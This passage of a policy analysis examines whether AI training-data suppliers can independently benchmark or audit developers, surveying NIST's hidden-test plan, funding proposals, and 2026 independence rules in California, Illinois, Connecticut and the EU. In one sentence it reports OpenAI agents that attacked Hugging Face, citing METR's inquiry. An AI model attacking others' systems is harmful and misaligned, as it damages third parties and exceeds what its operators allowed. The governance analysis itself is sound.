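The most severe remedy leaves D with no control over testing. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a plan for a similar arrangement, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*. Under the plan, data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers give NIST their models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

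D could take part as a data provider, supplying the questions while NIST ran the test and published the result. D could then not give a customer an extra attempt or leave out a poor score. It would still influence the choice of task and have its own copy of the questions, and the road map contains no rule against selling similar ones to developers. It would be sensible to require data providers to declare such sales, or to stop them while the test is in use.

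The programme is still tiny and does not yet compete with leaderboards for legal work or programming. It started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, which are semiconductor structures small enough to trap electrons, 10,000 on checking human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but has given no dates for its later phases. It warns in its *AITE FAQ* that the present scores may not carry over to new data and tasks.

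NIST has a good record with the same method, having tested face recognition software on hidden images for many years. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues call these tests the gold standard in that field. But this is a judgment about NIST's reputation, not a comparison with what private testers would have found. Developers also have to be willing to hand over their models, because questions sent to a developer's own servers would no longer be secret.

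Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose a less drastic arrangement that D could adopt by itself, which is to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. Content means the questions, answers and scoring rules, and design means what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues rate Scale's SEAL leaderboards high on privacy but only low to moderate on openness of design.

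The hardest part for D would be providing evidence that models with higher scores on its legal benchmark do better work for actual law firms, as judged by lawyers who had never worked for D. If the benchmark mainly rewarded D's house style, a study of this kind would have a fair chance of revealing it, but an ordinary account of how D recruits and checks its experts would not.

One weakness of the proposal is that it gives evaluators more freedom to favour a particular developer. Truong and colleagues say evaluators should hide the method for combining scores, among other things, and they cite economic models in which secrecy discourages gaming. If D announces that either coding or law will count double this year but does not say which, developers have to improve at both. But D could also wait for the results and pick whichever weighting puts X first. D could prevent this by giving the weights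 to an outsider before testing starts and publishing them afterwards.

### How three proposals combine these ideas

Three groups published plans in 2026 for organising the outside evaluation of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. Kalkar and colleagues (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), go further by proposing that developers no longer choose their evaluators.

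| Proposal | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January | Left open, with an urgent search for alternatives to payment by the developer | The developer, under standard terms meant to prevent shopping around | A non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government approves |
| Federation of American Scientists, September | Developers that opt in to an industry fee | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, through accreditation |
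| Kalkar and colleagues, November | All companies that need evaluation, through a compulsory fund | The fund's administrator | An oversight body that reviews some evaluations at random |

Brundage and colleagues rely most on disclosure. Auditors would have to reveal their financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. The cooling-off period would address job offers, which Bak-Coleman found missing from the AEF-1 checklist. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free from commercial influence. D would struggle to meet that standard because 30 percent of its revenue comes from X.

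The Federation's clearinghouse would assign auditors neutrally, as in Gujarat, but its fee is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad report could presumably stay out and keep hiring its own evaluators. The plan would then tend to miss the developers that most need neutral auditors, unless customers or insurers insisted that they take part.

Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by making the fund compulsory. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bidders. A developer could object to an evaluator that was unqualified or had a documented conflict, but it could not propose a more lenient one. The fund would pay the evaluator after each completed stage, with nothing extra for a favourable report or a longer list of faults. It would also reserve money for repeat evaluations, which neither the developer nor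 the original evaluator could block. Together, the reserve and the random reviews resemble the return visits by engineers in Gujarat more closely than anything else in these plans.

The plan also borrows a rule from Sarbanes-Oxley that would bar an evaluator from selling advice or remedies to a company it evaluates. Training data that D sells to X to fix a weakness found in D's own test looks much like a remedy, so the rule would probably exclude D from evaluating X. The plan combines this rule with assigned evaluators and a separate source of payment, so it also addresses income from data sales, which assignment alone would not.

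Some of the precedents cited for paying private evaluators from a common fund, and assigning them to companies, are weaker than they look because they don't go that far. American listed companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fees fund the board, which inspects auditors, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by a government agency rather than by private evaluators. Gujarat's pollution audits are a better precedent, although they involved a few hundred plants and measurements that engineers already knew how to make.

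Some people making these proposals would benefit from them. Brundage runs AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, all of which evaluate models. Chowdhury works for Humane Intelligence, which also conducts evaluations. A compulsory fund would create steady work for organisations like theirs. This is no reason to reject the plans, and people without experience of evaluation would probably have written worse ones.

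All three plans cover evaluations of a particular company or product. The rules would not apply to a leaderboard that D published at its own expense, so D would not need permission from a fund or a clearinghouse. They would affect D mainly if it wanted official work, or if developers could no longer cite its results to a regulator as independent evidence.

### Whether strict rules would drive out the experts

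The main objection to a strict ban is that too few people are qualified to evaluate AI already. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour strict rules, concede that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. Governments also depend on data suppliers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale released DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the federal AI centre CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Tests of dangerous chemistry need unusual expertise, and a rule excluding Scale might well have made the test worse or delayed it.

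The objection applies more strongly to the companies than to the people who work for them. Most of the doctors and lawyers who write rubrics are contractors, so an evaluator that sold no training data could hire them too. The suppliers' skill at recruiting and checking experts on a large scale would be harder to replace, because it takes money and practice, and a new non-profit would have little of either.

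A common fund could provide the money. Koivula and Tlaie, whose 2025 plan resembles Kalkar's, suggested that each leading developer contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. Mercor's first benchmark cost about $2,500 per task, so even $10 million would pay for about 4,000 such tasks, twenty times as many as the benchmark contained. The fund would have other expenses, but the cost of writing questions alone does not make data suppliers indispensable.

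The practice would take longer to acquire, and until then a rule could limit what suppliers do without excluding them. As NIST's plan allows, D could write questions for a public host to hold and run. Experts from outside D would write a share of the questions and set the rubrics. D's lawyers would still do most of the skilled work, and the host could give their questions less weight if D's customers' models did unusually well on them.

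## What the laws of 2026 require of an evaluator

In 2026 California, Illinois and Connecticut passed laws about outside checks on AI systems. The laws cover formal audits and official designations, so a data supplier can still publish leaderboards without permission. But to write the laws, legislators had to decide what makes an evaluator independent. The California and Illinois laws don't mention the sale of training data, so regulators and courts must work out how the general wording applies to it.

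| Law | What it sets up | Main date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation of independent verification organisations (IVOs) | State must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors who check compliance with state law | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
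| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers | Audits start on 1 January 2028 | Developer pays up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot with up to five approved verifiers | Planned start in July 2027 | None for developers that stay out |

### California's two acts

SB 813 creates an official status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers do not have to hire an auditor who holds it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to consider two conditions on independence when it writes the criteria for that status.

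One condition requires an IVO to manage its conflicts of interest, including by "ensuring financial relationships do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking of the IVO". It may charge the developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The other condition is that an IVO should have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" or on that party's affiliates.

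Company D, which earns 30 percent of its revenue from selling training data to developer X, would probably meet the condition on control, because D runs its own affairs and the text lists operational and managerial dependence but not financial dependence. A non-profit evaluator might have more trouble meeting it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. An evaluator that can't afford to test a model without the developer's help arguably depends on the developer operationally.

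D's data sales are a financial relationship, so the condition on money applies to them. But it excludes D only if the sales affect D's judgment, and outsiders can rarely prove that. The agency could set a numerical limit, like the 10 percent of revenue in the American rule for credit rating agencies, or accept a written conflict policy from D instead. It must first consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, some of whom would presumably work for D's customers.

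A designated IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or to funding that bears on its independence. It can redact trade secrets, and D would probably say that the size of its contract with X is one. Even so, this reporting requirement is closer than anything else in the American texts to the Financial Incentive Statement that Bansal and Maini proposed.

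AB 1405 is stricter. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars a registered auditor from any audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity". The audit fee alone doesn't count as such a relationship. This is a test of appearance, so nobody would have to prove that D's judgment had suffered. If X supplied 30 percent of D's revenue, D would very likely be disqualified from auditing X.

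It might also disqualify D from auditing developer Y. The act requires independence from the auditee, but its wording about relationships isn't limited to those with the auditee. A large contract with Y's competitor could reasonably be expected to affect D's objectivity about Y. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires disclosure in such a case but doesn't bar the evaluation.

The act also forbids an auditor to "evaluate the auditor's own work", which includes anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". A covered audit examines the controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, so whether training data counts depends on what the audit is about. D would be judging its own work if it wrote the examples that taught X's model to refuse requests about weapons and the audit examined that safeguard, but not if it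 had sold X only rubrics for legal memos. D could also argue that a ready-made dataset it sells to anyone, like those in Mercor's catalogue, was not developed "for the auditee".

AB 1405's rules on staff are better than AEF-1's checklist on the point Bak-Coleman complained about, because they bar anyone working on an audit from negotiating for a job with the auditee. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This second rule would miss most annotators, such as a chemist who spent the past year writing X's safety data as a contractor for D and so was never X's employee.

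Accounting firms that register can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. The agency can investigate complaints about any other auditor and remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

### Illinois and the words "financial interest"

Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ operations. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's safety requirements, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework.

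The independence rule bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may still pay the auditor "for its services", provided that the payment does not depend on the findings.

The Illinois rule is easiest to apply to ownership. Meta has a financial interest in Scale, so Scale could not audit Meta, although AEF-1's requirement on control might allow it. But the rule covers only financial interests between the auditor and the company it audits. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI.

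D's position is much less certain because the definitions in the bill's engrossed version omit "financial interest". In ordinary legal usage, the phrase often means shares, loans or a claim on profits. On that reading, X is D's customer but D has no financial interest in it, so D could audit X. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) interprets the clause more broadly, as excluding any financial interest other than payment for the service. Income from data sales is not payment for an audit, so D probably could not audit X, though it could argue that data sales are also "services". The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since X could hurt D more by cancelling a data contract than by withholding an audit fee.

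Under either reading, selling training data does not count as involvement in a model's development, because the Illinois clause contains no self-review rule. D could audit Y, recommend better safety training and then sell Y the data for it. The following year, D would be checking a safeguard it had helped build. The only obstacles would be the phrase "financial interest" and the general auditing standards that the act requires auditors to follow.

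The act penalizes the developer and sets no fine for an auditor that hides a conflict. If the Attorney General decided that an audit by D did not qualify, X could be fined for failing to obtain an independent audit. This may be enough to discourage X from hiring D, because X's lawyers would have little reason to risk a fine of up to $1 million and a dispute over the audit's validity when X could hire another auditor.

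The Illinois General Assembly also requires the auditor's report to list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. Readers should normally be able to see this part, because a personal conflict is unlikely to be a trade secret. They must trust the developer that redactions in the rest of the report are justified. The state must do the same, because the act gives no agency an explicit right to an unredacted copy (DLA Piper, 2026).

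### Connecticut, Ohio and Congress

Connecticut is trying out verification before requiring it. HB 5222 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations, and a public policy institute will evaluate the programme, according to an analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The bill's section on the programme replaces a similar one in an earlier bill, SB 5, whose stated purpose was to find out whether third parties could help ensure compliance with state AI and data privacy laws, according to the General Assembly. The auditing firm BABL AI gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date in SB 5.

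Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and that companies can earn seals of approval. A seal makes the choice of verifier more important, because a company can advertise the seal to people who will never read the underlying assessment. It is unclear from the official summary whether a data supplier could be one of the five verifiers, so D would have to ask the department.

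Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence for organisations that demonstrate independence from the AI industry, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Read literally, that requirement would exclude Mercor, which sells mostly to AI developers, and probably D too, whichever developer D wanted to assess. The bill had not become law when Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

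Neither had the two federal proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI, the federal AI centre, license most of the verifiers that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Scale already writes benchmarks with CAISI. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require an assessment every six months by verifiers that the Department of Commerce licenses. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill's main benefit would be a market for independent verification, which would draw engineers and auditors into the field. If that happened, regulators could more easily exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, since the usual objection is that too few others are qualified.

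### The European Union's rules

Article 31 of the European Union's AI Act has the strictest wording, but it governs work that data suppliers mostly don't do. It covers notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, before companies can sell them. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. Neither the body nor the staff responsible for its assessments may be directly involved in designing or developing high-risk systems, or do anything else that conflicts with their independent judgment, particularly consultancy.

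Suppose X makes a system that reads medical scans, and D's doctors labelled the scans. D probably could not certify that system. The act elsewhere treats labelling and annotation as part of preparing a high-risk system's data, which supports counting D's work as involvement in development. D could argue that it was not "directly" involved if it sold X a general dataset without knowing what X would build. D would also have trouble certifying a similar system from Y, because X is Y's competitor. If D had advised X on which data would improve its results, that would closely resemble consultancy.

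General-purpose models, the kind that leaderboards rank, come under different rules. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must make sure qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to AVERI's summary in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). At a workshop in July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, began to work out who counts as independent.

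The office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be "free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence". California's SB 813 lets an IVO have financial relationships as long as they don't affect its judgment, but under the Commission's wording an evaluator should be free from the provider's financial influence even if its judgment is unaffected. X can cancel 30 percent of D's business, which is hard to describe as anything other than financial influence.

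A low score for independence would not necessarily disqualify D, however. D might score badly on financial independence and very well on expertise, so the result depends largely on whether a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. Workshop participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence, and the office says its current views may change.

The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Its draft rules of March 2026 list what it should consider when judging their independence: shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, and contractual relationships in the previous 12 months. D's sales of training data to X are a contractual relationship, so the draft covers them more clearly than any of the American texts do. But the Commission only has to consider these criteria, so it could still appoint D.

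Uuk (2026) criticised these rules on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. His *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written in April when the rules were still a draft, pointed out that they did not require experts to declare their interests, although the Commission requires this of its scientific panel on AI. The draft also left out research funding and free computing, which matter more to non-profit evaluators than to data suppliers. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, bars experts who worked for a drug company in the past three years.

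Under Uuk's alternative, no appointed expert could have a current tie to any maker of general-purpose models, which would rule out D, Mercor, Surge and Scale. But until August 2028, people could join straight from such companies, because qualified evaluators are scarce. This seems a sensible compromise, since a lawyer who left D last month may still share D's idea of a good memo but no longer loses anything if X cancels its contract with D.

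### How the independence clauses changed

Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 were stricter than the final act. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) would have barred auditors from having any financial interest in the auditee beyond the audit fee, which would almost certainly have excluded D. Under the final act, the test is whether an interest would reasonably be expected to impair independence. This is fairer to an auditor with a trivial tie but leaves more room for dispute in other cases. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit, but the final act's ban on seeking such a job lasts only until the audit ends.

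Business groups opposed the bill for a different reason. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" and said a register without clear standards would produce audits of doubtful quality, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements. The Chamber's concern was reasonable, because the act tells auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But a conflict-of-interest rule doesn't depend on such standards, because an auditor can decline to examine its largest customer without an agreed way to measure a model's risks.

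SB 813 changed more between its early drafts and the final act. Under the early drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated the verifiers and written conflict-of-interest rules for them. If a certified model later injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier, so the drafts needed formal conflict rules. The final act makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" an injury case. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient auditor, and the act's softer conflict rules do less harm than they would have done under the early drafts.

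Every American law that addresses how auditors are paid still allows developers to pay their own. California and Illinois both prohibit fees that depend on the result, but neither adopted a pooled fund, and both still let developers choose their auditors. Some evaluators are uneasy about this. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, said in Fathom's article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that there will "always be the perception of loss of impartiality" when clients pay. He proposes an accreditor to supervise the auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, said in the same article that it is currently "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator. Fathom campaigns for the IVO model.

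AVERI has gone further than the laws require. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and its director, Miles Brundage, said that it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, as MINT Research reports. A charity with donors can work without developers' money, but a profession that must audit every large developer in Illinois every year probably can't. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the profession has only about a year and a half to build the expertise.

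### Public leaderboards and undisclosed ties

D's leaderboard falls outside all of these American audit rules. Ranking X and Y on legal questions is not an audit of their compliance with state law, so D would not have to register in California. Nobody hires D to produce the ranking, so the Illinois rule about hiring doesn't apply. D could also seek designation as an IVO for its audit work and mention the designation beside its leaderboard. SB 813 doesn't prohibit this, and readers could easily conclude from the designation that the state had approved the ranking.

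General consumer law might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and under the commission's guidance on endorsements, advertisers should disclose connections that readers would not expect and that could affect their trust in the endorsement. If X advertises its first place on D's leaderboard without mentioning that it is D's largest customer, the omission could mislead a law firm choosing a model. The case for deception would be stronger if X called D independent.

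A case against D itself would be harder to make. D sells data, not X's model, and most of the people misled by the ranking are not D's customers. D could argue that the US Constitution protects its ranking as an opinion, as credit rating agencies argued for years about their ratings. A regulator would also have to learn about the contract, which is usually private, and show that the tie would matter to a reasonable buyer. D would face more legal risk if it had promised that its rankings were free of commercial interests, because a regulator could then test that specific statement.

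One provision of the Illinois act could apply more directly to an undisclosed tie. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Most of the act takes effect only in January 2027, so the provision does not apply to Meta's July 2026 report, which counted Scale's FORTRESS test among its independent assessments without mentioning Meta's stake in Scale beside the results. A similar statement made after the act takes effect could bring a fine if the test concerned, for example, help with biological weapons and the Attorney General considered the omission material. The provision would not cover claims about coding or legal work, which most suppliers' leaderboards measure.
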